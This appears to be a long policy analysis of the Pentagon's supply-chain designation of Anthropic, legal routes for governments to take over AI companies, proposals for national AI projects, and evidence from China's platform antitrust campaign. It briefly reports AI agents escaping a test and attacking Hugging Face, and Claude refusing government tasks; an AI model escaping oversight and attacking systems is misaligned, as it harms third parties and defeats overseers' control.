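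The judges accepted that the Pentagon could cut all ties with Anthropic without examining Claude's uses system by system. They also thought an ordinary cancellation on the same grounds would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much, and noted that the company's reported value had since risen above $900 billion. Lin had given little weight to such figures because most of the growth came while her injunction protected the company.

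Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". The law firm writing in the National Law Review says that, under the majority's reading, a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying might count as a risk because it could deny the government access.

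### Why two courts reached different results

The rulings differ partly because the statutes do. Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive, and agreed that section 3252, which refers to an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, more clearly requires such a motive, so both rulings could be right on this point.

The courts also reviewed different acts. Lin reviewed a president's order to the whole government and a ban on private business that even the government's lawyers would not defend. The appeals court reviewed only the Pentagon's decision about its own supply chain, a far more ordinary one for a defence secretary to make.

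Their views of the facts are harder to reconcile. Lin treated the two limits as only contractual promises, because Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon did with Claude nor stop it. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able" to enforce its contract through training, and that a defence system might therefore "fail to engage" when needed. As evidence, his court cited tasks that Claude had refused for government users. Lin wrote that the known refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the appeals judges found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. That is true of every AI developer, so it better explains why the Pentagon might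 worry about AI suppliers in general than why it excluded Anthropic.

The two courts disagree on free speech. Katsas's court held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and pointed out that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it. Lin held that the punishment was a response to Anthropic's public criticism, which came days earlier. Both accounts fit the timing, since the refusal and the criticism happened in the same week. Michael's complaint about the press is strong evidence for Lin's view, although his memorandum also included several complaints about the contract.

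The appeals court also excused the lack of a prior hearing, finding that the Pentagon needed to act quickly and that Anthropic could contest the decision afterwards. The urgency is hard to see, given that the department allowed itself 180 days to remove the software and kept negotiating. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), CNBC reported that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

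### Where the case stands

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Its main argument is that the judges turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Its supporters include Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek (2026), *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November the government opposed the request, saying that the case raises no question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The September ruling stands in the meantime.

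Anthropic's win in California therefore freed it from the widest bans but did not return it to military work. Other agencies can use Claude. Pentagon contractors cannot use it "as part of the performance" of a contract, and it is unclear whether this covers, for example, personnel software that runs on Claude and serves the whole firm. Some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe, which would have part of the effect of Hegseth's ban even though the law does not require it.

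### Who should decide on lawful military use

The government's case rests on the principle, which most people would accept, that in a democracy elected leaders and the laws they make decide how the armed forces fight. Commanders cannot plan operations around a supplier's moral objections. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. That arrangement would work poorly during a missile attack. The Pentagon also worried about a later incident in which an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, although Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection.

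Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what they have bought. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

Anthropic relies on an equally familiar principle, that a company may choose what it sells and for what purpose. An engineer who thinks a product will fail at a task should also say so. If the law has not caught up with what AI can do, a promise of "lawful" use still permits a great deal of surveillance, and the officials who want that surveillance will usually be the first to interpret the law.

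These principles don't conflict as long as the two sides can stop doing business with each other. The Pentagon was free to buy from someone else, as Lin said, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. The principles would conflict if only one company could provide something the country needed. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, so in February the government had little need to compel Anthropic or to do more than end its contracts.

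One of those vendors, OpenAI, said in July that its Pentagon contracts also prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly the same limits it had called a security threat at another company. The terms may still differ in who decides whether a use breaks the limits, and Amodei told his staff in February that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". OpenAI also backs legislation on the riskiest military uses. Legislation would be better than either side's contract terms because it would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and voters could replace the legislators who wrote it.

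### Indispensable and a risk

The two threats of 24 February rested on contradictory premises. Using the Defense Production Act would have required officials to treat Claude as necessary for national defence, while designating Anthropic required them to treat Claude as a danger to it. The Argument pointed out the contradiction in its headline, *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential*, and Lin took it as a sign that the official reasons were a pretext.

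A supplier can be both essential and a risk, as when a town gets all its water from one unreliable company. If the Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse a task at a bad moment, it was consistent to try to remove the refusals and, failing that, to remove Claude. The appeals court understood the risk in this way.

The threats are much harder to reconcile with the fear of sabotage in Michael's memorandum. A government that suspected a supplier of sabotaging its products would be unlikely to order more of them, keep using them for six months or tell the supplier that a new contract was very close. In April the White House was also discussing work with Anthropic's Mythos model, and the NSA had reportedly begun to use it.

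Michael gave a simpler explanation on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, when he told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk because it doesn't want to do what the Pentagon needs. If such unwillingness is enough to make a company a supply-chain risk, officials have little reason to test the limits of the Defense Production Act. They can tell a supplier to change its terms or face exclusion, and a company with many customers among defence contractors may well give in.

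## Taking over an AI company

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has taken over a leading AI developer. Both usually get what they want through less drastic measures, such as threatening to exclude a supplier. After a takeover, officials would decide what the company researches, whom it employs and who can use its models.

### Four routes

In a purchase, the state agrees a price with the owners. The US government bought about 61 per cent of General Motors in 2009 to save it from collapse, sold its last shares in 2013 and lost more than $10 billion. A state can also buy a company gradually. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* raises the possibility that a government with a minority stake will enlarge it to gain control, and quotes President Trump's remark that he "should have asked for more" from Intel. Buying shares on the stock market would not give a government control of Anthropic,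 because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold the controlling shares.

Seizure with compensation does not need the owners' consent. The state takes the property under a statute, and a court sets the price if the two sides disagree. Officials have to choose what to take. If they took only a model's weights, the company could use the compensation to train a better model.

In temporary operation, the government runs the business during an emergency while the owners keep their shares. It usually leaves the managers in place and gives them orders. The government has to decide when it will hand the business back, who bears the losses and, for an AI company, who owns any model trained in the meantime.

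The last route is a state project that absorbs private staff and computers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists what might bring companies in: money, extra compute, good data, help with security, less bureaucracy, patriotism and legal compulsion. Such a project could hire away all the staff who make a company valuable without taking any of its shares.

### What the Takings Clause requires

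The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows the government to take private property, including a company, for public use only if it pays "just compensation". Courts interpret "public use" broadly. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take people's homes for a private development scheme, so a national security reason would almost certainly be enough.

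Just compensation normally means the market value on the day of the taking. Courts ignore changes in value that the government's own project causes, so officials could not announce a takeover, wait for the shares to fall and then pay the lower price. But the government doesn't have to pay in advance, and the owners might spend years in court before they get their money.

The Takings Clause covers more than land and buildings. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and model weights and training methods probably qualify. The clause also covers temporary takings. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha, and the owner lost its customers because it had no other plant. The court held in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) that the owner could claim compensation for the lost customer routes as well as rent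 for the building. An AI developer's claim could be very large, since its customers could move to a competitor within days.

Owners seldom get compensation when the government restricts a business without taking it. To decide whether compensation is due, courts weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the character of the government's action. Because restrictions can cost the Treasury nothing, as with the order that took Fable 5 off the market for 18 days, the government has a financial reason to control a company rather than own it.

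### The steel seizure and its limits

A seizure is unlawful if the president had no power to order it, even if the government compensates the owners. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills a few hours before a strike was due to begin. The companies' presidents continued to run the mills, but for the government. Truman cited no specific statute and relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief, arguing that a strike would endanger the troops.

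The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the constitution, and that neither allowed the seizure. The government returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act goes against the will of Congress. Truman's order fell into the weakest category because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes.

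The case still forbids a president to take over an AI company merely by declaring an emergency, but it does not prevent a seizure that Congress has authorised. Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to seize property lapse in 1953, which would count against a president who claimed the same power today. A surviving provision of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president take possession, with fair compensation, of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. Congress wrote it with factories and mines in mind, so a court would have to decide whether a laboratory that sells access to software is a "plant" and whether its model is among the "articles or materials" that the president can order.

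The Supreme Court still enforces such limits. In February 2026 it struck down most of the tariffs that Trump had imposed, and the government refunded $145 billion during the fiscal year, according to Reuters' *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years* (2026). The takeover of an AI company would be harder to undo than a tariff. If a court returned the company after eight weeks, as happened with the steel mills, officials would already have seen its research, and many of its staff might have left.

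### Telephones, railways and the atom

In July 1918 Congress authorised President Wilson to take control of the country's telephone and telegraph lines during the First World War, and his postmaster general, Albert Burleson, ran them from 1 August. The companies' managers stayed in place. Under a contract with AT&T, the government protected the company's dividends and paid it a percentage of the local companies' revenue. Burleson introduced a charge for connecting a telephone and raised long-distance rates by about a fifth. State regulators could not stop him, because the Supreme Court held that the resolution gave the federal government control of local rates as well. In April 1919 thousands of telephone operators in New England went on strike after he refused to negotiate over their pay, and service in much of the region stopped for nearly a week. The government returned the lines at the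 end of July, almost nine months after the fighting ended.

The owners therefore did well, while customers paid more and taxpayers covered a deficit. A government that wants an AI company's cooperation in an emergency would be tempted to offer a similar contract.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went much further by making the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission the only lawful owner of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of nearly all the plants that produced it. The act also banned patents on atomic weapons and made information about them secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private scientist working alone.

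| Case | What the government took | How long | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Operation of most lines | December 1917 to March 1920 | More than $1 billion |
| Telephones and telegraphs | Operation | August 1918 to July 1919 | A deficit of roughly $13 million |
| Steel mills | Formal control | April to June 1952 | No purchase price; a court ended the seizure |
| Atomic energy | Ownership of materials and plants, and control of information | Reactors until 1954, fissile material until 1964 | Little compensation, as the government had already spent about $2 billion building the industry |

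The atomic precedent, which supporters of a state AI project often cite, differs from AI in who owned the industry. By 1946 the US government already owned the atomic plants because it had paid for the wartime Manhattan Project, so it did not have to take a working industry from private owners. In AI, private companies own the models and most of the computers, and hundreds of millions of people use their products. The precedent is more useful as an example of how to run a publicly owned industry. Companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide ran the Atomic Energy Commission's plants under contract and employed most of the staff, so engineers could work there without becoming civil servants.

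### What one developer would cost

Anthropic's shares reached $122.18 on 3 December 2026, which put the company's value at roughly $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. That figure appears to leave out stock options and restricted stock, which a buyer of the whole company would also have to pay for. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives a value of $1.5 trillion with these included, at the offer price of $83. At the December price that becomes

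$1.5 trillion × 122.18 ÷ 83 ≈ $2.2 trillion.

The US government spent $917 billion on defence in the 2026 fiscal year. Buying Anthropic would cost about as much as two years and five months of that spending. Buying OpenAI would cost about as much as 16 months of it, at the valuation investors paid in November, as reported in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

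The compensation owed would depend on the date of the taking almost as much as on the company. On 25 November, when Anthropic's shares had fallen to $73.85, the same calculation gives $1.3 trillion. A government that took the company eight days later would have owed nearly $900 billion more, about another year of defence spending. Owners and officials would therefore argue over the date, and also over the value of the founders' and trust's special shares, which have no market price.

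The government would have to borrow the money. It already ran a deficit of $1.99 trillion in 2026 and paid $1.05 trillion in net interest, according to The Business Times' *US posts US$1.99 trillion budget gap for 2026 on spending rise* (2026). At an interest rate of 4.5 per cent, an extra $2.2 trillion of debt would cost about $99 billion a year. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, so it had no operating profit that quarter to put towards such a bill. The government would gain a valuable asset only if the company kept its value under public ownership.

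### China's legal protection and the Anbang takeover

Under China's constitution, lawful private property is inviolable, but the state may expropriate or requisition it in the public interest, under law and with compensation. The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since 20 May 2025, is China's first basic law devoted to private business. It provides that private firms have equal access to markets and may take part in major national research projects. It restricts unauthorised fees and excessive freezing of assets, and requires officials who expropriate property to stay within their legal powers, follow legal procedures and pay fair compensation.

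The Cairo Review connects the law to the Party's "two unwavering principles", its commitment to support both the state and private economies. But private businesses are also expected under the law to support the Party's leadership, and Chinese courts cannot strike down a national policy as unconstitutional, the way the US Supreme Court struck down Truman's order. Eleven months after the law took effect, Beijing ordered the parties to undo Meta's purchase of Manus. The law probably does more to deter petty extortion by local governments than to restrain a decision the national leadership wants.

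Anbang is the clearest example of how the Chinese government takes over a large private company. The insurer had grown very quickly by selling short-term investment policies and had bought the Waldorf Astoria hotel in New York.

1. On 23 February 2018 the insurance regulator announced that it was taking over the company for a year because illegal conduct might seriously endanger its solvency. China's insurance law allows this for up to two years. Prosecutors had charged the chairman, Wu Xiaohui, with economic crimes.
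2. A team from the regulator, the central bank and other financial agencies replaced the company's management. Policies stayed valid, and the regulator said Anbang would remain a private company.
3. In April an industry rescue fund under state control put in 60.8 billion yuan, then about $9.7 billion, and came to own 98 per cent of Anbang. Investigators found that much of the earlier capital was fictitious, and the private shareholders lost their holdings.
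4. In May a court sentenced Wu to 18 years in prison for fraud and embezzlement.
5. The team sold assets, paid out about 1.5 trillion yuan on short-term policies and moved the sound parts of the business into a new company, Dajia, in 2019. The regulator extended the takeover once and ended it on 22 February 2020, the last day the law allowed.

The takeover protected policyholders and finished on time. But Anbang did not stay private as promised, since the rescue fund still owned nearly all of its successor in 2020.

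Beijing could not simply take over DeepSeek or Moonshot as it did Anbang. The regulator had a specific power under the insurance law, and Anbang's finances were a reason to use it. No comparable law covers a solvent AI laboratory, although China's 2010 defence mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian property once the country's leaders have declared a mobilisation. The assets also differ, because an insurance policy keeps its value when the managers change, whereas an AI model is out of date within months unless its researchers keep working.

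### A single national project

Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that fears AI could cause human extinction, describe a "US National Project". The US government would bring the most advanced AI work under central control, stop unauthorised projects and try to reach AI far beyond human ability before any other country. They think the government may well attempt this, but they oppose it. They warn that China could overtake the project, terrorists could get hold of its models, or a rival could threaten war. They also see risks within the project, where hurried researchers could lose control of a system or officials could use it to seize power.

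The Manhattan and Apollo projects each took about half a per cent of US economic output in their most expensive years. The Treasury's estimate that the 2026 deficit was 6.2 per cent of output implies an economy of about $32 trillion, so half a per cent would be $160 billion. That is less than a quarter of the $720–740 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026. A government project on Apollo's scale could not outspend these companies, so the government would have to take over their data centres or spend several times Apollo's share of output.

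Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and the leading Western companies. He models it on the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for a group of governments that share the cost in tiers. The partners would start with a pilot, invest more if it worked, and only later add the remaining private projects. He ranks three kinds of project from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

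| | Private companies | National project | US-led allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids hostile racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are one researcher's judgements from September 2024, and he presents them as a contribution to an open debate. The F-35, which he uses as a comparison, became notorious for delays and overspending, which suggests that the project could have the same problems. Since he wrote, the US government has also cut allies off from American models, which may make them less willing to pay for a US-led project.

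### Would a takeover make AI safer?

The security argument for a takeover is that companies cannot protect their models from foreign spies. Belfield cites RAND Corporation research that defined five levels of security. In 2024 he found no company at the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A state can vet staff, guard buildings and keep computers off the internet. But Soviet agents such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed on the design of the plutonium bomb despite the Manhattan Project's strict security. A government can also require clearances and guarded data centres by law without owning the company, so the risk of theft alone is a weak reason for a takeover.

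Some supporters care more about who benefits and who is accountable. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes a milder argument that the public paid for much of the underlying research and will bear many of the costs of disruption, yet owns none of the result. A tax or a public fund could address that complaint without a takeover, but would not satisfy Ackerman, who objects to private control. The telephone precedent would not satisfy Ackerman either, because the government took command but largely let the owners keep their income.

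The most ambitious aim of a takeover is to stop AI companies from racing each other. If competing laboratories had a single owner, none would have to release a model early for fear that another would do so first. Sam Altman has said that it might be better if the government built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, although he thought this unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. The race would continue if the government took over only one company, because its competitors would carry on. Taking over every American company would still leave the race with China, and might make it worse if Beijing saw the project as preparation for an attack.

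Barnett and Scher rate the danger of losing control of AI as high under both a national project and light regulation. They rate the risk of misuse by outsiders as lower under the project, but the risks of war and a lasting authoritarian government as higher. They see one advantage in the project, which is that a government could stop it more easily than it could stop five companies. This helps only if the government wants to stop, and it might not want to after spending trillions to win a race.

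### Would the researchers stay?

The United States cannot force researchers to work for it. Buying their company could encourage them to leave, since it would immediately turn their stock options into cash. Ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 a year, far less than a leading AI researcher can earn. The government could avoid this cap by hiring through contractors, as the Atomic Energy Commission did, and could offer staff more compute than any company has. Some researchers would also stay because they are patriotic or think the work is safer in public hands. Resignations in the first few months would be an early sign of whether the government was managing to keep staff, before any delay in the models.

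China's travel limits could stop researchers from going abroad after a takeover, but the researchers could still resign.

Research might slow down even if every researcher stayed. The R Street Institute argues that competing firms discover by trial and error which ideas work, while officials would have to choose in advance. A state project would be more likely to succeed at one narrow task, such as finding flaws in military software, than at replacing the industry. The Manhattan Project tested a bomb 27 months after its Los Alamos laboratory opened in April 1943, but it had one goal that everyone could recognise when they reached it, and few physicists had a better offer during the war. An AI laboratory has to serve hospitals, programmers and banks, and its researchers can start their own companies.

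### Power in one government

The R Street Institute's strongest objection concerns speech. If the state owned the systems people use to find information, it could influence what they learn without banning any books. The institute quotes Greg Lukianoff, head of a free-speech organisation, who warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI would make it possible to "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself".

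Government ownership also weakens supervision. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics complained for years that it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress split it and gave regulation to a separate body. A department that owned the country's leading AI models would have the same conflict, and would also be tempted to hide its failures by classifying them.

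Supporters can reply that private owners already hold this power and that nobody elected them. A statute could limit a public owner by setting an end date, putting civilians in charge and leaving safety decisions to an independent agency. Belfield's allied project would add other governments, each of which could object to misuse. Such limits are easiest to write before a crisis. In 1918 Congress let Wilson control the telephone system for the whole war, and officials justified keeping control for months afterwards.

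### Stages and triggers

In July 2026 The Cairo Review described three stages that would probably come before an outright takeover in the United States. Most of the first two stages already exists in some form.

| Stage | Examples | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Testing, reports on incidents and computing clusters, security requirements | Mostly reached, through voluntary federal testing and state laws; federal reporting is not compulsory |
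| Conditional permission | Limits on release, approved users, a government say over cyber and biological abilities | Partly reached, with the controls on Fable 5 and the limited launch of GPT-5.6; open-weight releases remain free |
| Operational integration | Secret development work, military dependence, government allocation of computing capacity | Begun; Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA, but officials do not allocate the companies' computers |

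The stages need not come in order. Claude was running on classified systems before anyone restricted the release of a model, and the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in March while the NSA drew closer to the company. The last stage may also have advanced in December, when the government reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to confine some cryptography research to small teams that coordinate with the NSA.

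The essay also names four events that could push Washington towards the third stage or beyond it.

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold of danger. This has happened in cyber security, where Anthropic itself judged Mythos too risky for general release.
- The government loses sight of what companies are doing. This has happened in part. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, and according to California's attorney general, the company missed signs of the escape. No public evidence shows a major training run that officials discovered too late.
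- The armed forces come to depend on private models. This too has happened in part, since the military kept using Claude in the Iran war after it had fallen out with Anthropic. But the Pentagon also has other suppliers.
- A geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough. This has not happened on the public evidence, which still puts Chinese models some months behind.

One of these events has happened and two have partly happened, but none has led to a seizure, so the triggers are better predictors of tighter control than of a change of ownership. This fits the essay's forecast that the laboratories will end up like defence contractors, privately owned but closely tied to the state, because nobody could quickly settle the disputes a takeover would raise over compensation, patents, competition law and the constitution. Some legislators are nevertheless keeping the option open. A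 draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence.

The essay lists five conditions for a takeover by Beijing: an indispensable laboratory that resists guidance, a major safety or political incident, war or a similar crisis, a dangerous American advance while China depends on firms whose interests differ from the state's, and loss of control over computing power through foreign data centres or capital. American models have made such an advance in cyber security, but Chinese laboratories have shown little open resistance. Manus came closest to the last condition when it moved to Singapore and took American money. Beijing cancelled the sale and let private investors arrange to buy the company back, although the founders were in China and Beijing could have demanded much more.

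## Judging whether intervention reduces concentrated power

A takeover would clearly move power from a company's owners to a government. Other interventions are harder to judge because it can be unclear who gains the power a company loses. A fine may give the company's customers more freedom, or it may make every company in the industry afraid of the regulator. An analyst can find out by comparing what people could do before and after the intervention.

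### Four things to compare

- How many independent developers remain? These are the companies that can train a leading model without another developer's money, computers or permission. The count depends on how strictly the analyst applies this test. Moonshot AI looks independent until one learns that Alibaba bought a large stake in it in 2024. The analyst therefore has to use the same test for both dates.
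- Who can veto a release? If the veto moves from a chief executive to a minister, power is as concentrated as before.
- Who can refuse an order? The best evidence is a real refusal and what followed it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, lost its military work and still sold shares to the public for a record sum. Chinese AI companies have less room to refuse, because the state controls the advanced computing they need, which according to the Jamestown Foundation makes conformity a condition of doing business.
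- Who can find out what happened? Courts, legislators and journalists can only check a decision if they can learn what officials ordered and why.

Adding the answers up into a score would be a mistake, because ten developers that one official can stop are not obviously better than five that nobody can stop. Something other than the intervention may also have caused a change between the two dates, so the analyst needs to compare the affected companies with similar ones that the government left alone. Researchers have tried to do this for China's 2020–2023 campaign against its internet platforms.

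### What the campaign did to share prices

Economists measure the effect of an announcement by its abnormal return, the part of a share's movement that the general market does not explain. *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga* (Khoo, Lai and Tian, 2025) estimates that Alibaba's Hong Kong shares had a negative abnormal return of between 8.6 and 18.2 per cent when the market regulator, SAMR, announced its investigation. The shares rose by up to 7.3 per cent when SAMR imposed the fine of $2.8 billion, apparently because investors had feared something worse.

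The fine equalled only 4.2 per cent of the value that Alibaba lost around the two announcements, which implies a loss of about $66 billion. The case also cut Alibaba's gross profit margin by an estimated 7 to 9 per cent, based on a comparison with a "synthetic Alibaba" that combined data from similar firms to represent the company without an investigation.

Alibaba's share price may have fallen because investors expected the company to lose the extra profit it made by shutting out competitors, in which case its power shrank. Or investors may have feared what officials would do next, in which case some of its power moved to the state. The lower profit margin supports the first explanation, and the rise in the share price after the fine supports the second.

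Competitors' share prices could help show whether an intervention reduces concentrated power, since they should rise if investors expect fairer competition. *Impact of Antitrust Events on Firm Market Value* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that they did rise when a Chinese investigation began, but Khoo and colleagues found mixed results for Alibaba's competitors. The unadjusted prices looked much worse, with Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and JD.com together losing nearly $200 billion in market value in two trading days (Los Angeles Times, *Alibaba antitrust probe causes concern on what’s next for Chinese tech*, 2020).

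Huang and colleagues also studied American platforms between 2010 and 2022 and found only minor effects from US and European antitrust actions. They think investors react more strongly in China because the regulator acts faster and has more discretion.

Share price changes over longer periods are harder to interpret. Zhao notes in *Regulating big tech in China* that an index of Chinese internet shares fell by 52.2 per cent between February 2021 and March 2022. But China also introduced new data laws in those months, and investors worried that American regulators would force Chinese companies off US exchanges.

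### Fewer start-ups, or start-ups elsewhere?

Rong, Sokol and colleagues, in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, found that after China restrained its large platforms, fewer new firms entered the affected industries relative to other industries, the opposite of what would be expected if the platforms had been keeping newcomers out. They studied 168 Chinese industries for a year before and a year after February 2021, when China's antitrust guidelines for platforms took effect. Six large platforms had a strong presence in 41 of these industries, and the other 127 served as the comparison. After the guidelines, monthly investments in the affected industries were 22.66 per cent lower relative to the others, and the number of new firms 17.37 per cent lower.

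The words "relative to the others" matter a great deal here. *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, an early draft by Rong, Sokol and colleagues (2023), gives the average monthly number of venture investments per industry, excluding those the six platforms made themselves.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 affected industries | 3.43 | 3.08 | −0.35 |
| 127 other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 | +1.34 |

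The gap between the two changes is 1.69 investments a month, and about four-fifths of it comes from growth in the other industries. Investment in the affected industries hardly fell. Total venture investment in China rose from $86.7 billion in 2020 to a record $130.6 billion in 2021, according to Park's *Despite Big Tech Regulations... Last Year, China's Venture Capital Investment Hits Record*.

Some money may therefore have moved from shopping apps to other fields. If so, comparing the two groups exaggerates the damage, because each investment that moves lowers the average for the affected industries and raises the average for the others. The number of new firms is stronger evidence of a chilling effect. It fell by about half in the affected industries and by a third elsewhere.

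The two groups had followed similar trends before the guidelines, and when the researchers picked 41 industries at random 500 times, the average effect was close to zero. These tests show that something unusual happened to the affected industries, but not that antitrust rules caused it. School tutoring was one of the 41 affected industries, and in July 2021 Beijing restricted private tutoring under a separate policy. New Oriental, a large tutoring company, lost more than 47 per cent of its share value, according to a student thesis (Li 2022). Online games and finance, also among the 41, faced new rules of their own.

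None of these studies measured innovation directly. Rong and colleagues report that new firms in the affected industries resembled the big platforms less than before, which could reflect either new ideas or caution. In The Strategist's interview *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang says the campaign let the state steer investors towards "hard tech". DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, the year the campaign ended, so it did not stop new AI developers from appearing, but whether it helped them is unknown.

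### Did the big platforms lose ground?

Baum and Bryson (2025) reach a more favourable result in *Policy lessons from China*. They used data on 1,142 listed firms from 2019 to 2022 and found that China's new competition rules reduced concentration in the main markets of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Growth in those markets also fell.

They measured concentration by the firms' stock market value because they considered official figures unreliable. Part of the measured fall in concentration could therefore reflect investors' fear of the government. Suppose three firms are worth $60 billion, $20 billion and $20 billion, so that the largest has 60 per cent of the total. If a frightening speech halves the largest firm's share price, it then has 30 ÷ 70, or 43 per cent, even though it has lost no customers.

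Zhang thinks the campaign entrenched the dominant companies and brought few if any benefits. She also sees the state's golden shares in their subsidiaries as a sign that the state advanced while private investors retreated. Her view is compatible with Baum and Bryson's result, since a company can keep its customers while investors mark down its value and officials gain a say in its decisions.

### Did the June shutdown send users to Chinese models?

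When the US government had Anthropic take Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, many commentators expected Chinese developers to gain. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, thought the withdrawal might give Chinese open models a big boost. aicentral, in *The Undercut*, later wrote that American firms' use of Chinese AI "surged during the blackout", but gave no separate figures for the 18 days the model was unavailable.

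The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to hundreds of models and counts the tokens (fragments of words) that the models read and write. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, gives weekly shares for eight vendors.

| Share of tokens (per cent) | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
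| Zhipu (GLM models) | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Five Chinese vendors together, including Zhipu | 66.8 | 67.6 | 67.2 | 65.8 |

The article concludes that Zhipu took Anthropic's users, but the Chinese vendors' combined share of traffic did not rise, so Zhipu probably took much of its new traffic from other Chinese companies. Zhipu also released a better model, GLM-5.2, four days after the shutdown began. Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points when measured from its launch week, but by only 1.5 when measured from the week before. Zhipu's gain is also smaller than it looks, because its older model already had nearly 2 per cent of traffic in early June, according to the article's daily figures.

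The move to Chinese models was well under way by then. They had handled more than 30 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic every week since 8 February, up from an average of 11 per cent in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that by mid-September they had led American models for 20 weeks in a row, so their lead began around the end of April, about six weeks before the June letter.

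Price explains much of this. An OpenRouter employee told CNBC that Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 per cent less. The start-up Lindy moved all its requests from Claude to DeepSeek in June, and its chief executive said it did so to save money (Quartz, 2026). The models must also do the job well enough. Thomson Reuters now reviews documents with a model it built on Alibaba's Qwen instead of Claude, and its technology chief said companies do not need ever larger and more expensive models (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*).

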